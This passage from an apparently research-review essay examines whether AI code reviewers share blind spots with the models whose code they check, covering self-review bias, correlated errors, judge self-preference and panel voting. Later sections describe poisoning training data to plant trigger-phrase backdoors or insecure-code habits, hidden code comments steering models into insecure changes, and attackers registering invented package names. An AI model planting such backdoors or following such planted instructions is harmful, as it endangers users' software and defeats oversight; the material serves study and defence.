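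Lu and colleagues also suggest why self-checking adds so little for some strong models. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already checked its work may have corrected the errors it can detect. This explanation doesn't require the model to be biased towards its own work, and it is similar to Xiang and colleagues' explanation of why Claude's self-review had no effect.

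Checking helped more with logic and mathematics than with factual knowledge, because a finished Sudoku is easy to verify, while a fact is hard to verify without already knowing it. The missing ownership check seems closer to a factual question, since finding it requires knowing that invoices are private. A model from another family helps with such a flaw only if it has that knowledge or requests it.

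### Reviewing in a fresh session

Some of a model's apparent bias toward its own code comes from the conversation in which it reviews that code. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had models write fixes for real software issues and then rate whether each fix was correct. In some tests, the model rated the fix in the same conversation where it had written it. In others, which used fresh-context review, the user presented the same fix in a new conversation and the model rated it there.

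The ratings separated good fixes from bad ones best in a new conversation, where the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated the fix in its next turn and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in a single response. The ratings of faulty fixes rose more than those of correct ones. In another test, hidden comments in the code led models to write insecure changes, and in one setting models were five times as likely to approve these changes in the original conversation as in a new one. Giving a model more room to reason didn't consistently help.

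Telling the model who had written the code made little difference to its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues attributed the code to the model itself or to another model, average ratings differed by no more than about half a point out of ten. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* recommends a prompt that describes the change as "made by another engineer". On this evidence, starting a new session probably makes more difference than using that wording.

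In a new session, a model could tell its own good fixes from its bad ones with an AUROC of 0.99, which leaves almost no room for a model from another family to do better. The tasks were fairly simple, though, and Khullar and colleagues didn't test long working sessions.

Song found a much smaller effect. Claude's F1 was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original conversation, not a significant difference. The effect may have been smaller because the errors were planted. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was strongest for work the model had just produced, and often disappeared when they inserted another model's work into the conversation as if it were the model's own. Claude had planted Song's errors in separate sessions, so it hadn't made them in the conversation where it reviewed them. Asking Claude for a second review in the same conversation did lower F1 significantly, to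 21.7%.

A new session seems to help reviewers more than testers. Konstantinou and colleagues found that testers who could still see the faulty code missed about as many faults in a new session as in the old one. This is possibly because a tester can copy a wrong answer from the code in any session, while a reviewer's task is to question the code. The explanation is tentative because the two experiments used different models and faults.

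### Searching for vulnerabilities

Few security experiments compare a model's review of its own vulnerable code with its review of other models' code. Blain and Noiseux had each model review only its own programs. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) did the same and ranked Mistral-7B-Instruct best overall at detecting and repairing vulnerabilities in its own code. Each model reviewed different programs, so a model could rank highly because the flaws in its code were easy to spot.

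Rahman and colleagues tested a method for choosing the most secure of a model's programs. The chosen program was secure 67.5% of the time when the model that wrote the programs also audited them, and 74.3% of the time with one fixed outside auditor. Choosing at random would have given about 54%. Models auditing their own code therefore did better than chance, but the outside auditor did better still. The programs came from models of very different ability, some as small as DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, so the outside auditor may have done better because it was more capable than many of them.

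In the same study, the task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the model that wrote it explained 6%. Models from different families therefore tend to write insecure code for the same tasks. This result concerns builders, but it suggests that much of the overlap between a builder's errors and a reviewer's could come from the difficulty of the task.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives results for several families on one set of code samples, of which 78 were vulnerable and 72 were safe:

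| Model | Vulnerable samples missed | Safe samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex 5.3 (OpenAI) | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 20 | 24 |
| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 7 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 6 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 8 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 8 | 33 |

The two Claude models missed few vulnerabilities but raised many false alarms, while the OpenAI models missed more vulnerabilities. A Claude reviewer would therefore probably catch flaws that an OpenAI reviewer missed, but partly because it flags more code overall. OpenAI could get some of the same benefit by making its own reviewer flag code more readily. These totals also don't show whether Opus and Sonnet missed the same samples, so they can't show whether the two models share blind spots. All the models failed on some of the same samples, and switching between model families wouldn't help with those.

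Xiang and colleagues found the opposite pattern of false alarms, with Codex reporting too many faults in Claude's code. How often a model family raises false alarms may depend heavily on the task and the prompt.

How well a model finds vulnerabilities also depends on the task. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested GPT-5.5 and two Claude models on vulnerabilities that Airbnb had confirmed and fixed in its own software. Many involved faulty permissions, like the invoice route. When the models reviewed the change that had introduced each flaw, GPT-5.5 did best and found 57% of 40. When they searched the whole repository with the flaw already in it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best and found 69% of 49. The 95% intervals are wide, at 42% to 72% for GPT-5.5's result and 56% to 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

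Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also read the models' working. One family was better at turning a suspicious piece of code into a concrete attack, while the other read more files and found problems that the first had passed over. This is a good argument for using two families, but it rests on their complementary skills, so such a pair could be useful whichever model or person had written the code.

### The case for a reviewer from the same family

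Companies that sell these tools disagree about which reviewer to use. In April 2026, GitHub added a reviewer called Rubber Duck to its Copilot coding tool, which used GPT-5.4 to review work in Claude sessions. GitHub argued that a model reviewing its own work has "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots". In May, GitHub (2026) added a Claude reviewer for GPT sessions.

In GitHub's tests on difficult coding problems, adding a GPT-5.4 reviewer to Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. GitHub reports no test with a Claude model as the reviewer, and a second Claude session might have closed as much of the gap.

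Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, state that OpenAI's Codex uses the same underlying model, with different tasks, to generate and review code. They argue that a good reviewer needs special training and good tools. Access to the whole repository and the ability to run code helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further. They also argue that finding a fault in a code change takes less work than writing a correct change, so a model can catch errors it could have made itself.

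They trained the reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, even though it would miss some errors, because developers ignore a reviewer that is often wrong. A comment is worth making only if

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} > C_{\text{checking}} + P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each C is a cost. Xiang and colleagues' results support this priority, since Codex's false corrections did more damage to Claude's drafts than its missed errors did. None of these arguments requires the reviewer to come from the builder's family, though. An outside model with the same training, tools and fresh session would have the same advantages, but a company can more easily train and equip its own model.

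OpenAI's data give some sign that its reviewer is weaker on code from a related model. Of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, 46% led to code changes, compared with 53% for changes written by people. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computation. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, but acknowledge that they have no clean direct measurement of whether the model avoids its own checks.

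The bugs in Codex's code may have been harder for any reviewer to find. Running another company's reviewer on the same two sets of code would help check this. If its results fell by as much on Codex's code, the bugs there were probably harder. The test could also understate the problem, because its known bugs were ones that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed. If that model came from the same family, the test would be missing bugs that the whole family overlooks. Checking for this would require bugs from another source, such as failures after release.

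## Comparisons of errors across many models

An experiment with two or three models can't show whether the overlap between their errors is typical. Researchers can instead compare the mistakes of many models, pair by pair, on the same questions. They may not need to run the models themselves, because public leaderboards, which rank models by test scores, often publish every answer. A set of 349 models gives 60,726 pairs, enough to estimate whether models with the same developer or similar ability tend to make similar errors.

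Two models that fail on the same question can give different wrong answers or the same one. In the rental example, a tester who repeated the builder's mistake would pass the program, but one who made a different mistake would at least see a failing test and look into it.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions on academic and professional subjects. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, 349 models answered 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options.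 Two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic adds to this agreement when the others stay fixed:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models of average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
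| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

By these estimates, two Hugging Face models from the same company with the same architecture (the design of the network) would agree on about 54% of their joint errors. Random choice accounts for 13 percentage points of that, and the shared company and architecture account for 14. The other 27 points also appear between models that share neither.

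All the recorded characteristics together explained 34% of the variation between pairs of models on Hugging Face, so a common vendor alone can't explain most of it. This fits Ghanem's prediction that vendor labels are a poor guide to correlated failure. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3, but the two models gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so combining them would have added almost no diversity.

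Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time when both were wrong. The 60% figure shows that models tend to make the same mistakes, but not that they do so because of their shared origins.

### Allowing for accuracy

Looking only at questions that both models got wrong leaves out how often that happens. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that uses every question, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It builds on an older measure, error consistency:

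$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is how often two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often that would happen if their errors were independent. Without the correction for c_exp, accurate models would look similar just because they are usually right. For example, two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions.

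Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. CAPA counts agreement only on the same option, and it uses the probability that each model gives to each option instead of just its top choice. If the models give option o the probabilities p₁(o) and p₂(o), then

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \text{average over questions of } \sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2) \times \text{average of } \frac{1}{m-1}$$

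where p̄ is a model's average probability for the right option and m is the number of options. The last term is the chance that two models which are both wrong happen to land on the same wrong option.

For example, two models that are always fully confident might each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are wrong on 12 questions, and they choose the same wrong option on 9 of those. Both are right on 72, so their observed agreement, c_obs, is 0.72 + 0.09 = 0.81. If they answered independently, the expected agreement would be 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, so CAPA is (0.81 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.45. If they had chosen different wrong options on all 12, CAPA would be 0.19. Error consistency would be 0.50 in both cases.

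Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its own group from other developers, so that direct descent couldn't explain any similarity. Average CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

### Hard questions again

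CAPA corrects for accuracy but not for differences in difficulty between questions, the problem Eckhardt and Lee identified for programs. Suppose a tenth of the questions are hard. Two weak models each fail on 40% of the ordinary questions and 80% of the hard ones, while two strong models each fail on 2% and 70%. The models in each pair fail independently of each other on any given question. Error consistency is nevertheless 0.06 for the weak pair and 0.52 for the strong pair, because about 80% of the strong models' errors are on the hard questions, compared with 18% of the weak models' errors. Measured similarity can therefore rise with ability even if the models have nothing in common except which questions they find hard.

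Goel and colleagues considered this explanation but found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. They concluded that difficulty wasn't an important confounder, though they describe the analysis as preliminary. Their analysis doesn't fully answer the objection, because the effect in the example comes from mixing easy and hard questions and wouldn't appear among the hard questions alone.

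Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested the objection on the same two leaderboards. (Nikhil Garg is also an author of the paper by Kim and colleagues.) They fitted a model from educational testing, in which model j answers question i correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\,\theta_j + d_i)$$

where θ is the ability of the model, d is how easy the question is, a is how strongly the question separates able models from weak ones, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. Once each question had its own difficulty, the correlations that remained between models' errors shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

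This evidence for difficulty is weaker than it seems, because the fitted difficulties come from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the affected questions get a high fitted difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting the formula to OpenAI's models alone. Those models' errors appeared unrelated, and the correlation emerged only as models from other companies were added. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement. So leaderboard answers alone can't show whether a question is hard for everyone or only for current language models. Human error rates on the same questions would help, because people don't share the models' training.

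### Judges that favour similar models

In most of these comparisons, every model does the same job. The closest case to one model building and another verifying is one model judging another's answers. Kim and colleagues graded models this way, using the answers of each company's most accurate model as the key for all the others. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the judge gets 20 wrong and the other model gets 40 wrong. Both are wrong on 15, and they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those. The judge accepts those 9 errors and rejects the other model's correct answers to the 5 questions that only the judge got wrong, so the other model's measured accuracy is 64% instead of 60%. On HELM, judges consistently overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own company, and underrated models that were better.

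Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them by CAPA, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation was due to accuracy, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

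The effect also appeared with similar models from different families, so choosing a judge from another company doesn't necessarily avoid it. These findings are correlations. As Goel and colleagues point out, to show that similarity causes the favouritism, researchers would need to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

### Preference for a model's own output

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare summaries of news articles. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries tended to prefer them more strongly.

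Later work has considerably reduced the estimated size of this bias. A model that gives a wrong answer often can't identify the right one, so it may vote for its own by mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) measured how the vote changed when the judge's own inferior answer was replaced with an equally inferior one from another model. On one set of open-ended requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of winning and other models' inferior answers 32%, a bias of about 7 points. Across four earlier experiments that the paper repeated, mistakes of this kind accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining bias also appeared in stronger models. On the same requests, it was around zero for the three smallest Qwen2.5 models and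 12 points for the largest.

More recent results disagree about whether the bias persists when the judge doesn't know who wrote what:

- Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whoever had really made it.
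- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. Judges favoured answers from their own family by about the same amount.
- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) includes coding problems. On an index where 1 means no self-preference, judges scored 1.48 among the outputs they found most predictable and 1.88 on outputs they recognised as their own.

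These findings are compatible if judges respond to the writing itself, since medical answers and programs have a recognisable style and a bare selection has very little. Code review would then be subject to the bias even when the reviewer isn't told who wrote the code. But a reviewer that prefers its own program won't necessarily overlook its flaws, since it could rank its own invoice route first and still report the missing ownership check.

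### How many votes a panel is worth

If one reviewer might have the builder's blind spots, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take a vote. The effective number of votes expresses how much correlation weakens that remedy. Let each of k judges' errors have variance σ², and let φ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The average of their errors then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\big(1 + (k-1)\varphi\big)$$

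With n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

which is the correction that Ma and colleagues applied to test suites, with the same upper limit of 1/φ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent votes nine models from seven families are worth. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. A judge was wrong if it disagreed with the human majority. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual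 error rates would have been right on about 94%.

Kohli attributes only 7% to 14% of this shortfall to common difficulty, depending on how finely the items are grouped. But the grouping measures difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, so it misses items that are clear to people but hard for models. For example, when all nine judges were wrong, about half of the mistakes were "contradiction" labels where people had chosen something else. The judges seem to have misread the label's meaning in the same way, much as a builder and a tester might both misread a specification.

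Two larger panels gave similar results. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models, each under three prompts, to check product descriptions. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on Kohli's task and two related ones.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
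| Li and colleagues, three tasks | 32 | 0.43 to 0.49 | 1.97 to 2.23 |

(The correlations for Li and colleagues follow from their effective votes.)

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. Scarinci and colleagues' panel matched the reference labels 95.0% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. That comparison is biased towards the panel, because for 89% of the reference labels, the researchers had accepted the label when the panel agreed with it. The number of effective votes also depends on what is measured. When Li and colleagues compared the spread of their judges' labels with the spread of human labels, instead of counting errors, the same panels were equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 people by one measure and 4.2 to 6.5 by another.

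Choosing a panel's models carefully can help more than adding models. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two models in each. The removed models ranked 1st to 6th in accuracy and their replacements ranked 15th to 32nd, yet the panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and their diversity by 25% to 56%. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the small gains in accuracy may not carry over to new items.

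In security review, one convincing report of a flaw is often enough without a vote, so the relevant figure is how often all the reviewers miss the same flaw. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

### Same model, same family or neither

Scarinci and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. But each family had only one model, so 0.53 is the correlation between one model's answers to different prompts. By the formula, three prompts to one model count as 1.5 independent votes, and one prompt to each of three models counts as 1.8. As this predicts, using three models was more accurate (91.8%) than using one (89.9%).

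Models from the same family share errors only slightly more than models from different families, if at all. In Kohli's panel, the errors of the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44, as did those of the two Meta models, while models from different families averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs were all between models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern when small models estimated quantities. Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, and errors in answers from different models correlated at 0.37 to 0.60, with no detectable difference between related and unrelated models.

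Replacing a second copy of the builder with any other model seems to make errors clearly more independent. Choosing a model from another company adds little further independence on average, and none for some pairs of models.

### Do abler models err more alike?

Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both conclude that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If so, independent checks will become harder to find as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite when twelve models wrote programs: the stronger models' errors overlapped less with those of other models. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for commonsense questions, so the disagreement isn't simply between exams and code. Among its twelve models, the five pairs with the most similar failures consisted entirely of weaker open models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the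 least similar pairs.

Much of the conflict may come from which models the researchers compared. Goel and colleagues compared strong models with other strong models. Nogueira and colleagues compared each strong model with all the rest, most of which were weaker. In their least correlated pair, GPT-OSS wrote fully correct programs 80% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 45%. Kim and colleagues' regressions cover both situations. Relative to two models of average accuracy, they imply these changes in how often a pair chooses the same wrong answer:

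| Pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation above average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |
| One above, one below | −2.3 points | −2.6 points |
| Both one standard deviation below average | −0.4 points | −8.3 points |

A strong and a weak model agree slightly less than two average models do, as Nogueira and colleagues would expect, while two strong models agree more. Both conclusions could therefore be true, with strong models becoming more like each other and less like weak ones.

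The corrections for accuracy also differ. The maximum possible value of Nogueira and colleagues' score is lower when two programs fail different numbers of tests. Identical failures on ten tests give a score of 3.0, but if one program fails a single test and the other fails that test and four more, the score is 1.0, even though the weaker program shares the better program's only failure. This alone could make strong models look distinctive. Jaccard similarity has a similar limit, and the commonsense study used a version of it adjusted for ability.

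Kim and colleagues' main measure has a different weakness, since it covers which wrong answer two models choose but not whether they fail on the same questions. They also report agreement as a share of the questions that either model got wrong. By that measure, pairs of strong models are still unusually alike on HELM, but on Hugging Face strong pairs and weak pairs are equally alike, both about 2 points above average. If models failed independently, strong pairs would be less alike than weak ones, because better models have fewer errors to share. The Hugging Face result therefore still tends to support the paper's conclusion, though less clearly.

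Multiple-choice exams may exaggerate the similarity of strong models. When an able model errs, it is more likely to choose the most plausible wrong option, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect. If the key is wrong for 3% of questions, nearly a third of the apparent errors of a model that scores 90% may come from the key, and other able models will be marked wrong on the same questions for the same answers. For a model that scores 50%, the share is at most 6%. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in one benchmark that all 37 models missed, sometimes with the same answer. Some of those questions may be hard, and others may have a faulty key.

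Nogueira and colleagues' choice of problems could have pushed their result the other way. They started with 1,651 problems and removed 824 as too hard because most programs written by six earlier models had failed them badly. Strong models would probably have failed together most often on those problems. Every study also covered a narrow range of models. The Hugging Face data consist mostly of open models, many of them adapted from the same few originals, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest systems.

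To test this for code, researchers would need to compare strong models from several developers with each other, and weak models with each other, on problems that include the hardest ones. Each comparison should match programs by the number of tests they fail and record the wrong outputs as well as the failures. The measure of difficulty should come from an outside source, such as human programmers' results. If unrelated strong models still shared more failures than unrelated weak ones at the same level of difficulty, the findings of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues would hold for code too. Nogueira and colleagues' published data would allow a first attempt, but two of their three strongest models come from OpenAI.

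### From exam questions to code

Most of this evidence comes from tasks in which a model picks an option or assigns a label, and Kohli warns that correlations may differ for code review. Correlated errors also occur in other formats, as in the study of estimated quantities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. That figure overstates how similar the models' reasoning is, because surprising events make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. For example, two people who predict a 50% chance of heads before every coin toss have perfectly correlated errors.

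The results probably carry over best to reviewers who judge code as vulnerable or safe, since that is also a labelling task. They are less informative about reviewers who can use tools, because a model answers an exam question without being able to check its answer, while a reviewer of the invoice route can log in as a second customer and see whether the invoice appears. One of the patterns also holds for builders. In Nogueira and colleagues' programs, a model's errors resemble each other more than they resemble those of different models.

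The specific numbers shouldn't be used to predict how many flaws escape in software. When two models give the same wrong answers in an exam, one may still catch the other's mistakes when its task is to look for them. *Accepted but Wrong* used models' tests to decide whether to release their own and one another's library repairs. Models let through slightly fewer of their own wrong repairs than of other models'.

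## Studies that trace shared errors to training, lineage and alignment

Two models may give the same wrong answer because they learned from the same text, one was derived from the other, their developers rewarded similar behavior, or the question is hard. To distinguish these causes, researchers have to change one while holding the others fixed, or trace a particular error to its source. Most experiments of this kind measure something simpler than insecure code, such as a preference for an animal, so their results apply to software only by analogy.

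### The same flaws from different models

Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024), in *How secure is AI-generated Code*, had nine models write about 331,000 C programs. They then used a formal verifier, which mathematically analyzes what a program can do, to search each program for an input that would trigger a flaw. The verifier found flaws in at least 62% of the programs, proved 8% free of the flaws it checks for, and gave no conclusive result for the rest. The share of flawed programs ranged from 51% for Llama2-13B to 67% for Gemma-7B.

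The same three types of flaw were the most common for every model: reading input without limiting its length, following a pointer that points to nothing, and following an invalid pointer. Together they made up three quarters of all flaws, but their proportions varied a lot between models. Unlimited input accounted for 43% of GPT-4o-mini's flaws but only 9% of Llama2-13B's.

Tihanyi and colleagues attribute the pointer errors partly to unsafe examples in the training data. They also found that the models used C keywords about as often as human programmers do, which suggests that the models learned their style from human code. The similarity doesn't show that the models learned their flaws from that code, because anyone can easily make these mistakes in C. The study didn't vary the training data or compare the models with people who wrote the same programs.

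Smaller studies have the same limitation. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, found vulnerabilities, most of them critical or high in severity, in code from all seven models they tested. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical requests for three office scripts, and 9 of the 17 types of flaw appeared in code from all three products. But Claude Code, which reviewed all nine scripts, was told to list at most five flaws in each and listed exactly five every time, 45 in total, so the products were bound to have similar totals. The requests also made some flaws more likely. For example, one asked for a script that fetches any web address the user supplies, and a missing check on that address was among the flaws.

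*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much of the pattern is common to all models. Six recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, wrote 1,050 programs. For each model, the researchers built a profile of the security-scanner warnings that tended to accompany visible features such as a login form. They then used the profiles to predict the warnings in new applications.

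With one scanner, the share of warnings that could be predicted fell by 16.4 percentage points, a factor of 1.36, when another model's profile replaced the model's own. These figures imply a fall from about 62% to 46%, so another model's profile could predict nearly three quarters of what the model's own profile could. The rest was specific to the model, and a reviewer from another family might have a better chance of noticing those flaws.

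The shared errors need not come from shared training data. Any author may make the same mistakes when writing a login form, and Rahman and colleagues found that the task explained far more of the variation in insecure code than the model did. Only 74% of the scanner's warnings were correct in a manual check, and false alarms that it raises on everyone's code would also make the models look more alike.

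### Invented package names

Programs often rely on packages, ready-made software that developers download from a public registry. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious software under one of those names. These errors help researchers trace where shared errors come from, because the invented names are very specific and anyone can check them against the registry.

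Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 2.23 million package recommendations from 16 models and found that 19.7% named packages that didn't exist. They took 500 of the requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back every time for 43% of these requests and never for 39%. Different models seldom invented the same name. Of the distinct invented names, 81% were each produced by only one of the 16 models, even though the sample included several models each from the GPT, CodeLlama and DeepSeek families.

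A replication with newer models, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), complicates this. It put the same set of requests to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Together the models invented 2,282 distinct package names, and each of the five invented the same 104. Those 104 are less than 5% of the names, but they account for 42% of the times a model recommended a nonexistent package (2,699 of 6,363).

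In the 81% figure from Spracklen and colleagues, each name counts once, however often it appeared. Counting every occurrence is a better measure of how often a second model would repeat the first one's mistake, and by that measure the overlap is much larger.

Vendor was again a poor predictor of which models made the same errors. Churilov measured the overlap between two models' invented names by Jaccard similarity, as Song did for reviewers' findings. Across ten pairs of models, the overlap averaged 0.22 and was highest, at 0.34, for DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-lowest overlap, at 0.18. Churilov can't tell whether the DeepSeek and OpenAI models share training data or just form names in similar ways.

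Spracklen and colleagues tried to trace the names to their source. Only 0.17% of the invented Python names were packages that had existed when the models were trained and had since disappeared, though the researchers had expected many. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, so the models had probably learned real names and attached them to the wrong language. Most of the names remain unexplained. Of the 104 common names in Churilov's study, 54 differ from a real package's name by one character, so many of the most widely shared errors may be real names that the models got slightly wrong.

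Spracklen and colleagues also changed the training data, which gives much stronger evidence of cause. They fine-tuned two models on 560,000 responses from which they had removed every invented package. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's rate of invented package names fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, and CodeLlama 7B's fell from 26.3% to 10.3%. However, the share of programming problems that DeepSeek solved on its first attempt also fell, from 51% to 25%. The experiment shows that training data affect how often a model makes this error. It doesn't show whether the remaining errors were the same in both models.

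Another test in the same study resembles pairing a builder with a verifier. The researchers asked four models whether particular packages were valid, using names that each model had produced itself and names from the others. Precision and recall, two measures of accuracy, never differed by more than 0.06 between a model's own names and other models' names. GPT-3.5 did slightly better on its own names, while GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama did slightly worse. A model that had invented a name was therefore not much more likely to accept it later, contrary to what one would expect from Ghanem's argument about shared weights.

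The result of that test may not carry over to the missing ownership check. The models tested are old, and a model can judge a package name without understanding the program, while recognizing the missing check requires knowing what the application is for.

### Poisoned training data

Someone who plants harmful examples in public text can, in principle, give many models the same fault. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many examples this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

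At every model size, 250 documents were enough to poison the model, but 100 were not. In this experiment, success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training text. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of that text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

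This is direct evidence that one source can cause a shared failure, because the researchers controlled how many of the documents each model saw, and models of different sizes all acquired the same fault. The experiment still differs from the case of concern here in several ways. Gibberish is easier to notice than an insecure route, which can look normal. The researchers also made sure that every model saw the documents, while companies select and filter their data differently. When the researchers taught a model a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger, further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

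Most experiments with code have studied the model that writes it. Ghanem cites a study by Schuster and colleagues in which a few crafted files steered a code-completion model towards insecure suggestions. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) describes poisoning three older code models so that they would write vulnerable code in place of secure code, without needing a trigger phrase. The researchers then tried three existing ways of detecting the poisoned examples. Two of them, which analyse a model's internal representations, failed to isolate the examples. The third, static analysis, missed some and raised false alarms.

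A reviewer trained on the same planted files might accept the insecure code as normal, or it might still recognize the flaw because it also learned from unaltered security guides and bug reports. A test is needed to determine which happens.

### Traits that pass between related models

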